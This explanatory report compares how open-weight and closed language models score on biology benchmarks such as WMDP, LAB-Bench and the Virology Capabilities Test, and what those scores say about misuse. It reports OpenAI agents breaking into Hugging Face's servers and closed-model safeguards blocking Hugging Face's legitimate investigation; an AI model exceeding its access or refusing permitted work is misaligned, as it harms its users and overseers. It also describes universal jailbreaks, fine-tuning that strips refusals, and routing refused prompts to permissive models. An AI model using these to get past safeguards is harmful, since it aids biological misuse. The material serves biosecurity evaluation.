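# How far open-weight language models trail closed ones on biology tests, and what the tests show about misuse

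## Open-weight and closed models, and why their biology scores are compared

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, such as a chatbot website or a connection for other companies' software. Researchers have tested both kinds of model, released from 2023 onwards, on the same measures of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, chiefly WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Open-weight models have generally reached a given level of performance later than closed ones. The length of that delay matters to people who work on biosecurity, the prevention of accidental or deliberate outbreaks of disease, because a handful of companies can monitor how people use an ability and cut off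 those who misuse it only until an open-weight model has the same ability, when no company can do so for every copy.

### What publishing the weights allows

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has billions of them. During training, the developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of text, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The resulting weights are stored as a set of files. The model's ability to answer biology questions depends on these weights, and so does its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because developers train the same weights further to make the model refuse.

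Anyone who holds the files can therefore use and change the model without asking its developer. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of chosen examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that, so a small firm can adapt a published model to legal drafting, or a university group can improve the model's performance in a minority language.

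Many people call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, whereas most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Some also restrict how people may use their models, as Meta does in its Llama licences. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms bind anyone in practice, citing allegations that Chinese military researchers used Llama despite an explicit ban. The weights matter most for misuse, because a person who has them needs neither the training data nor the developer's consent.

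The term "closed" also covers a range of arrangements. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, but the model is still closed because its weights stay on machines OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights may also sell a hosted version, where it can enforce rules that it can't enforce on downloaded copies.

These are the main families on each side:

| Family | Developer | Access | Approximate dates |
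|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | Open-weight | From 2023; Llama 4 in April 2025 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Mostly open-weight | From 2023; new versions into 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Open-weight | From 2023; R1 in January 2025 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | K2 in July 2025; K3 in mid-2026 |
| GLM | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Mostly open-weight | From 2023; GLM-4.5 in July 2025 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Open-weight | August 2025 |
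| GPT | OpenAI | Closed since GPT-3 | GPT-4 in March 2023; GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | From March 2023; Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | From December 2023; new versions into 2026 |

OpenAI releases both closed and open-weight models, and gpt-oss was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Chinese developers have supplied many of the strongest open-weight models since DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of tests. Moonshot ranks its own Kimi K3 behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but ahead of some closed models in particular categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

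### What a developer can do with a closed model

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that its developer runs or rents. The developer can therefore record the request, screen it with a separate filtering program, close the account of a user who breaks the rules, and fix a weakness for all users at once.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes these controls in use. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) recounts one of them. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible, and it had links to a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator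 returned under new identities. When Claude refused a prompt, the intermediary service that the operator used sent it to other models with more permissive safeguards. The comparison of scores matters here because a refusal does little to stop a user if another model of similar ability will answer.

Monitoring is also limited because a company cannot tell from a record of requests what the person wants. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

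Safeguards on closed models also fail under direct attack. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, government testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer forbidden requests across many topics, and found one in every system they tried. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find and apply a jailbreak that worked on biological misuse requests was ten minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. A well-defended closed model is best thought of as difficult and risky to misuse, but far from impossible.

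A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these means. Users can run the files on hardware the developer never sees, without the filters that ran on its own servers. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The published model keeps the refusals trained into its weights, but anyone who has the files can remove them with further training. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, said her team found this cheap and fairly trivial to do on the open-weight models it studied.

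A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a listing, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Closed weights could end up in the same position if they were stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they judged that some companies' security might not stop the most capable attackers.

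### The case for publishing, and the case against

Open weights most obviously benefit researchers. A university group can examine a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and look for flaws that the developer missed. An essay on an AI safety forum, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, ranks the loss of human control over very powerful AI as the gravest danger and argues that open-weight models can reduce that danger, other things equal, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI.

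Privacy is another reason, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to an outside company. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, listed this confidentiality among the benefits of published weights. It also expected published weights to help groups with fewer resources take part in AI development and to reduce a few large companies' control of the market.

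Lower cost also explains why demand for open-weight models is strong. The bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). This is one company's own figure for one kind of work, and the saving depends on having suitable hardware or renting it cheaply.

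Users of open-weight models also don't depend on a provider, which may raise its prices, retire a model or refuse a legitimate request. Hugging Face had legitimate requests refused in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into its servers. CBS News reported that safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the company's investigation of the break-in as an attack and blocked it, so its staff used open-weight models instead.

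In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They conceded that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and NVIDIA sells chips that run both open and closed models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further than the letter, arguing that open models are not inherently more dangerous and that government restrictions on them are the greater present risk.

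The case against publishing weights is strongest for the most capable models. Few people object to open weights for a model too weak to help anyone do serious damage. If a model could give such help, the worry is that its users can remove the refusals, nobody can monitor them, and the release is permanent. Bengio and colleagues discuss weighing this by marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. By that standard, the first open-weight model to reach some level of ability may add a good deal of risk, while the tenth adds very little. Bengio and colleagues also point out that this standard can make every release look acceptable while the total risk grows, if each goes only slightly beyond the last.

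### Dual-use knowledge

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, as much of practical biology does. One example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, and students learn it early in their courses. It often produces nothing. The sample may have held too little DNA, a contaminant may have interfered with the reaction, or someone may have left out an ingredient. An experienced technician narrows down the explanations by checking whether a comparison sample known to contain the target gave a result. A language model that can reason in the same way would save an afternoon for a student or anyone else running a PCR, whatever their purpose.

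Biology test scores are awkward to interpret because the same knowledge can help or harm. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on problems that novices meet when following a laboratory procedure, such as contamination or an unclear instrument reading. A good score is welcome to anyone developing a vaccine, but it also suggests that expert advice has become easier to get for people whom no expert would agree to help.

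### Lag, uplift and the questions that follow

The closed frontier is the reference line for comparing the two groups over time. It is the best score of any closed model released up to a given date, so it never falls. The lag at a given score is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach that score and the release of the first open-weight model to do so.

Suppose a closed model scores 60 on an invented 100-question test in January 2024, and another closed model scores 75 in September. No open-weight model gets past 48 until November 2024, when a new one scores 62. The lag at a score of 60 is ten months, from January to November. In November the open-weight model is also 13 points below the best closed model, but that gap cannot be converted into months. If no open-weight model has reached 75 by December 2025, the lag at that score is known only to be at least fifteen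 months.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year on tests of general ability, but the lag can change with the test, so it may be different in biology.

The lag matters for safety because it may give society time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or foresee an ability and when malicious users can make practical use of it. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight models match those systems some months later, without safeguards that anyone can enforce, the buffer is roughly those months. This holds only if the safeguards on the closed models worked in the meantime and the matching scores reflect an ability that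 would help someone in practice.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their results.

A benchmark score is a different kind of evidence, because the model answers alone and nobody tries to act on its answers. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long path that also requires materials, laboratory work and a willingness to go through with an attack. Three questions remain: how large the lag is on biology tests, how it has changed since 2023, and how much it shows about the help an open-weight model would give someone intent on harm.

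## How WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test are built and scored

Estimates of the lag start from test scores, and a score of 50% can reflect very different levels of ability depending on what earns a point. WMDP mostly tests knowledge of facts from the scientific literature. LAB-Bench consists of research tasks, such as reading a figure or finding the mistake in a procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) draws on problems that virologists have encountered in their own laboratories, and its marking is much stricter.

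### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 four-option questions at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). A public list of questions about making a weapon could help someone make one, so they wrote proxies, which are questions about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. A model that cannot answer these probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

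For biology, the writers began with a threat model, an outline of the stages someone would have to complete to develop a biological weapon. They then wrote questions on six topics that correspond to those stages, including viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy) and the history of biological weapons.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question, and two more specialists screened each biology question solely for sensitive content. Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, but kept the 122 biology questions removed this way as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after training meant to erase the dangerous knowledge. This is the main evidence that the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones.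 It is suggestive, but it comes from only two models, and the same writing process produced both sets of questions.

Sources give different numbers of biology questions. Li and colleagues count 1,520 in their breakdown by topic. Ho and Berg (2025) give 1,273 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of the biology tests that eight AI developers use, and other researchers work with the same number. The 122 deleted questions are too few to explain the difference of 247.

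Ho and Berg think that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than a laboratory task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of the biology questions come from freely available papers that developers probably included in their training data, so a model may have memorised a fact without understanding it. They therefore take a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but do not take a high score as proof that it could combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

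### Correcting for guesses

Li and colleagues score a model on WMDP by giving it questions with four options and recording which letter, A to D, it assigns the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

A simple formula moves that starting point to zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and let c be the chance that a blind guess is right. Its expected score is then

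s = k + (1 − k) × c

and solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 0.25. A raw score of 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 33%, and a raw score of 85% becomes 80%. The correction also widens a ten-point gap between two models to a little over thirteen points. Developers usually publish raw accuracy, so readers have to make this correction themselves before comparing scores across tests.

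The formula assumes that every answer is either known or guessed at random. But test-takers often have partial knowledge that lets them rule out an option or two, and some questions contain clues that have little to do with biology.

### WMDP-Bio answers that the options give away

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of dangerous biology by leaving it out of the training data, which requires a reliable measure of what the model knows. The paper reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. After the correction for blind guessing, that score would count as knowing 28% of the answers, even though anyone could follow the rule without understanding the questions.

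They then gave three open-weight models the four options for each question without the question itself. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. Memorisation of the published test is unlikely to explain the result for at least one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.3, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

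Some of this success probably comes from knowledge of virology. If one option is a true statement about how a virus copies itself and the other three are false, someone who knows virology can pick the true one without seeing the question. The 405 questions probably include some like this and others where length or phrasing gives the answer away, and the experiment can't tell the two kinds apart.

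O'Brien and colleagues removed all 405 questions and kept the remaining 868 as a "robust" version. One of their small models, trained on unfiltered data, scored 53% on the full test, 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the robust version. Corrected for chance, its score was 37% on the full test and 24% on the robust version.

The researchers also built a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them. They calculate how probable the model finds each answer on its own, adjust for length, and count the most probable as its choice. They had to leave out questions with answers such as "all of the above" because of this procedure.

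Open-weight and closed models can both use these clues, so the clues don't necessarily favour either group. But because of them, almost a third of WMDP-Bio may be of little use for telling which of two good models knows more biology.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, released LAB-Bench in July 2024. The benchmark has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, intended to show whether a model can do the tasks that make up biological research (Rodriques, 2024). FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and withheld 20% to check for contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the withheld ones was probably trained on the published ones.

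AI developers use four of LAB-Bench's eight categories when they assess biological risk. The question counts below are for the public portion of the test and come from Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a ready-to-run version.

| Subset | Public questions | What the test-taker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Work out what is wrong with a laboratory procedure |
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpret and manipulate DNA and protein sequences |
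| FigQA | 181 | Answer a question about a scientific figure, supplied as an image |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Plan or interpret a multi-step experiment that joins pieces of DNA |

The writers of ProtocolQA took existing protocols, the written instructions for laboratory procedures, and introduced errors into them. An invented question of the same type could use PCR, the DNA-copying method. In each cycle of a PCR, the technician's machine heats the sample to about 95 °C to separate the two strands of DNA, then cools it so that copying can begin. In the altered protocol, the heating step is at 75 °C, and the technician finds no copied DNA at the end. The test-taker must choose the change that would fix this:

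- A. Raise the heating step to 95 °C.
- B. Double the number of cycles.
- C. Store the finished sample at a lower temperature.
- D. Use a larger gel to look at the finished sample.
- E. Insufficient information to answer.

The answer is A, because at 75 °C most of the strands stay paired and can't be copied. Someone who doesn't know this can still rule out C and D, which concern what happens after the copying, and then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between A and B. Rodriques lists the fact that test-takers can succeed by elimination among the main limitations of LAB-Bench, and recommends checking results with questions that have no answer options. OpenAI wrote its own open-answer version of ProtocolQA.

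Ho and Berg doubt ProtocolQA for different reasons. Its errors are inserted on purpose and may not resemble the ones people make in the lab, and a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol, which is public.

CloningScenarios is the hardest of the four. Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier that cells will copy, and the questions come from situations in real projects. Rodriques expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes for each. The set has only 41 questions, 33 of them public, so one public question is worth three percentage points. If a model's underlying success rate is 50%, the standard error on the public set is about nine points, compared with 1.4 points on the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio. A five-point difference between an open-weight and a closed model on CloningScenarios therefore means very little.

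### How LAB-Bench treats "I don't know"

Option E in the PCR question is a feature of the real test. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a study that ran four of the LAB-Bench categories, describes the layout: the correct answer, the wrong answers and an "Insufficient information" choice, in shuffled order. A model that picks this choice is abstaining, and three figures are needed to describe its performance:

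- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- precision = correct answers / questions on which the model did not abstain
- coverage = questions on which the model did not abstain / all questions

Accuracy is precision multiplied by coverage. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right. Its accuracy and precision are both 50%, and its coverage is 100%. Another model answers only 60 of the questions and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 45%, its precision is 75% and its coverage is 60%. The first model has higher accuracy, but a scientist who wants to avoid wrong answers might prefer the second, which gave 15 of them rather than 50.

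A model that knows very little can still score well above chance on precision. For example, a model might abstain on 80 of 100 questions and answer only the 20 on which two of the four substantive options look clearly wrong. Guessing between the remaining two, it would get about ten right. Its precision would be 50%, twice what blind guessing would give, while its accuracy would be 10%. Rodriques saw this pattern on CloningScenarios, where some models beat chance on precision without being able to work out any of the answers.

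The human scores on LAB-Bench are also an unreliable baseline. FutureHouse let its human participants use any tool except AI chatbots, but tested the models without tools. This favored the humans on SeqQA, where ordinary DNA software can do much of the analysis. But the CloningScenarios questions were so laborious that many participants did not think them worth the time. Rodriques warns that the resulting human score, which is the basis for any claim that a model "exceeds human level" on CloningScenarios, may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists.

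In May 2026 some of the same developers published a successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks, most of which continue the original categories. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report that models scored between 26 and 46 points lower on it than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. The new version replaces multiple choice with open answers, but some tasks also require models to find the relevant paper or file themselves, so the drop can't be explained by the loss of answer options alone.

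### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. The test covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers pick up from colleagues and rarely write down. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to say what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team collected questions for the Virology Capabilities Test. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, many of them at an American Society for Virology conference. The recruits averaged just under six years of experience. In all, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities.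 People without virology training then tried the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed the questions they could answer.

That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. A model that can't process images can attempt only the text-only questions, so its score isn't comparable with one on the full test. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them. It left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

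VCT-V2, a newer edition of the Virology Capabilities Test, was released in July 2026 and has 107 text-only questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on it. Scores from the two editions should not go on the same trend line without a check that the editions are equally difficult.

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it tests practical knowledge that matters for work with animal viruses. They are still wary of concluding from any test in this format that a model would help an amateur.

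### Why 50% on VCT is harder to reach

SecureBio can present VCT questions in several formats but recommends multiple-response, in which the test-taker sees a list of statements and must select every correct one and no incorrect ones. There is no partial credit, so a model that selects only two of three correct statements scores zero on that question.

Under this rule, someone who guesses by tossing a coin for each of a question's n statements has only a 1/2ⁿ chance of getting the whole question right. VCT-V2 questions have four to ten statements, so the chance ranges from about 6% down to 0.1%. Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 50% to 47% on four-statement questions and barely changes it on ten-statement questions. On a four-option test such as WMDP, the same correction lowers 50% to 33%.

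Partial knowledge also earns a lower score on the VCT than on four-option multiple-choice questions. Someone who can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average. On a VCT question with four statements, someone who is sure about two and guesses the other two is right 25% of the time. With ten statements, someone who is sure about five and guesses the rest is right about 3% of the time.

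The marking rule is also harsh on people who judge most statements correctly. The table shows the expected score of someone who has the same chance of judging each statement correctly, assuming for simplicity that errors on different statements are unrelated.

| Statements in the question | Coin-tossing | Right on 80% of statements | Right on 90% of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 41% | 66% |
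| 7 | 0.8% | 21% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

If a model judges each statement independently and with equal accuracy, a 50% score on seven-statement questions means it judges about 91% of individual statements correctly. Ho and Berg note that in SecureBio's own comparison of formats, models also did worse on the multiple-response version of VCT than on either a simple multiple-choice version or an open-answer one.

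If a model's accuracy on single statements rises from 80% to 90%, its score on ten-statement questions more than triples, from 11% to 35%. A jump in VCT scores over time may therefore come from a fairly modest improvement in knowledge, and a large gap in points between an open-weight and a closed model may exaggerate the difference in their knowledge.

### What the experts' 22.1% shows

To measure human performance, SecureBio had expert virologists answer VCT questions in the multiple-response format. Each expert received questions matched to the areas in which they said they were most competent, and could use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%.

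The marking rule accounts for a good part of the specialists' low score in their own field. An expert who misjudges one statement gets no credit for the question, even if the rest are right. On the assumption used in the table, a person would score about 22% on five-statement questions by judging 74% of the statements correctly, and on ten-statement questions by judging 86% correctly. The questions are also harder than a virologist's usual work, because SecureBio chose problems that virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance.

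The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio takes the experts' low average score to mean that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus of their field. It finds the best models surprisingly good at this, perhaps because they have learned from what many specialists have written about their experience. Another possible explanation for the low average is that some answers in the key are debatable. SecureBio reports a few cases in which several models consistently disagreed with the key, and Ho and Berg describe the questions as so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement. However, they doubt that errors in the key could affect close to half the test, given how thoroughly SecureBio reviewed it.

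A model that scores well above 22.1% gives answers to written questions that are closer to the reviewed consensus than those of the average specialist with internet access. SecureBio makes the comparison fairer by comparing a model with each expert on the questions that expert answered, then reporting the percentage of experts it beats. Neither comparison measures practical laboratory skill, and in a real laboratory the expert could also ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

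Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 described VCT as saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart, because models had passed the expert baseline of 22.1%. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and models had plenty of room to improve.

Li and colleagues, who built WMDP-Bio, did not provide a comparable human baseline. They compared models with random guessing and with GPT-4, which was among the strongest models available at the time, so Ho and Berg had to take a human reference score from later work.

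### SecureBio's later tests

SecureBio has since extended the same approach to other areas of biology, and its April 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 describes three newer tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) are both text-only and modelled on VCT. HPCT covers practical work on a small group of viruses that an expert panel considered especially worrying for misuse, and *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 100 questions in its July 2026 release. MBCT covers techniques that every molecular biology laboratory needs, such as cutting DNA with enzymes or detecting a particular protein in a sample, so a high score is less specific to dangerous work. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions about advanced knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes free-form answers, and SecureBio grades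 each one against a list of points it must include and points it must not.

SecureBio compares models with human experts on these tests too, but experts often answer only some of the questions. On WCB, the one expert who did better than the GPT-5.5 version answered only two questions. Some models also refuse many of the questions for safety reasons, so SecureBio reports refusal-corrected scores, which count only the questions a model answered. These scores work like precision on LAB-Bench and have the same weakness, because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the ones it answers.

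## Why the same model gets different scores on the same test

Two scores on the same test are not always comparable, even for the same model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives two scores for Grok 4, a closed model, on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The version that xAI sells for use in other companies' software scored 60%, and the version on its consumer website scored 71%. xAI does not explain the difference. An open-weight model that scored 65% would be ahead of Grok 4 or behind it, depending on which score was used for the comparison.

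### Refusals

Raw scores favour open-weight models because the newest closed models tend to refuse more questions and a refusal usually scores zero. On its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

Refusals can greatly lower a model's score, as an example from cybersecurity shows. The first version of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on a test of exploiting software flaws because the model had refused every task. A later version replaced the zero with 78.1%, a figure from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards.

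Refusal-corrected scores avoid such absurd results but can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a closed model refuses 35 questions on an invented 100-question test and gets 39 of the other 65 right. Its raw score is 39% and its refusal-corrected score is 39/65, or 60%. An open-weight model answers everything and gets 52 right. The closed model is 13 points behind on raw scores and 8 points ahead after the correction. Which model knows more depends on how the closed model would have done on the questions it refused:

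| Refused questions it would have got right | Its score on all 100 questions | Against the open-weight model's 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 35 | 49 | 3 points behind |
| 21 of 35 | 60 | 8 points ahead |
| 28 of 35 | 67 | 15 points ahead |

The correction is accurate only in the middle row, where the model would have done equally well on both sets of questions. More generally, let r be the share of questions a model refuses, a its accuracy on the ones it answers, and b the accuracy it would have had on the rest. Its score on the whole test would be

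S = (1 − r) × a + r × b

and the refusal-corrected score, which is simply a, overstates this by

a − S = r × (a − b)

If the refused questions are harder, and a model would score 20 points lower on them than on the questions it answers, the correction for refusals adds 7 points too many when the model refuses 35% of questions and 18 when it refuses 90%. Models probably refuse the more hazardous questions, but nobody has shown that these are also harder. If they are, refusal-corrected scores favour closed models.

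A high refusal rate also leaves very few questions to score. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher on the HPCT questions they answered than the pre-release GPT-5.5, which answered nearly the whole test and scored 64.7%. But if a model refuses 90% of a 100-question test, its score is based on ten questions and has a standard error of around 15 points. SecureBio marks such models with a warning in its charts.

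Testers can reduce the problem by scoring both models only on the questions that both answered, although this doesn't measure how they would do on the rest. A better solution is to test the closed model without its filters. OpenAI switched off the biological filter on its service for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, and the model then refused no questions on VCT and 0.1% of those on HPCT. Most outside researchers cannot get this access.

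It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal, either. On some tasks that required software tools, GPT-5.5 wrote that it could not help, then gave a partly correct answer. SecureBio's corrected scores for those tasks exclude every run with such a statement, including some successful work.

### How often models refuse hazardous questions

SecureBio researchers have also measured refusals directly, with the benchmark *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. A model that serves the general public should refuse 398 of these and answer the other 144, which are harmless even if some come close to dangerous subjects. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. A panel of three other models then judged by majority vote whether each reply contained what the prompt had asked for.

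The share of hazardous prompts that models refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, refused less than half. The researchers also tested four closed models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run:

| Model | Access | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
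| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open-weight | 47.1% | – |
| gpt-oss-20B | Open-weight | 37.1% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% | – |

Three of the four closed models had changed by 12 points or more. Gemini's refusals now came almost entirely from a filter on Google's service, which had produced no refusals in the first run. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes these shifts as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. A closed model's raw score on a biology test can therefore change from one month to the next while its knowledge stays the same, a problem that a downloaded copy of an open-weight model doesn't have.

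Older closed models refused far less often than recent ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 generation refused roughly 11% to 26% of the hazardous prompts, while the GPT-5 generation mostly refused between 47% and 73%. So refusals probably lower the raw scores of recent closed models more than those of earlier ones. On a chart of raw scores over time, this would make open-weight models appear to catch up faster than they did.

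BioTIER's refusal rates can't be used to correct scores on other tests, because refusals depend heavily on the questions. GPT-5.4 refused 73.3% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, 35% of HPCT and about 16% of World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge. Refusals are less of a concern on harmless questions, since most of the 52 models answered over 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its refusals were concentrated on prompts close to dangerous subjects.

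BioTIER also measures how easily a user can turn to a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in at least four of ten runs, and no combination of models answered more than 388. But Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or usable, so these figures are an upper limit on the information a user could get. They also did not try jailbreaks, which would lower the refusal rates of closed models.

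### Questions with images

Some open-weight models, including gpt-oss, accept only text. They cannot attempt the 221 VCT questions that come with an image, so their scores depend on how the tester handles those questions. Suppose a text-only model gets half of the other 101 questions right. If the tester counts the image questions as wrong, the model scores about 16% on the full test, which understates its knowledge of virology. If the tester reports only the text questions, the model scores 50%, and a reader might compare this with a closed model's score on all 322.

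Text-only questions also overstate the ability of any model, open-weight or closed, that processes images poorly. On FigQA, the LAB-Bench category about scientific figures, Grok 4 scored 29% and Grok 4.20 scored 66%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) attributes the improvement to training on images. Such an improvement would not affect a text-only VCT score.

A smaller set of questions also gives a less precise score. At a score of around 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points on 101 questions and a little under three on 322.

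### Reasoning time, tools and repeated runs

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better if they can write more. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 can both answer with or without reasoning, but xAI published their biology scores only with reasoning on. These choices make sense for finding out the most a model can do, but they favour closed models if an outside tester runs an open-weight model with default settings or cuts its reasoning short. A developer that tests its own model is also likely to know which settings suit it.

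Tools can also raise scores. With web search, a model can look up answers on a test meant to measure what it knows. Search may be one reason Grok 4 scored higher on VCT on the consumer website, though xAI does not say whether the model could search during the test. But on BioLP-Bench, which involves finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the website version scored 44% and the other version 47%.

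Scores also vary by chance, because a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. SecureBio averages at least ten runs, and it reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on VCT. That margin presumably covers only the variation between runs. With 322 questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions is almost ten times as large. xAI's model cards from 2025 do not give the number of runs for their biology tests.

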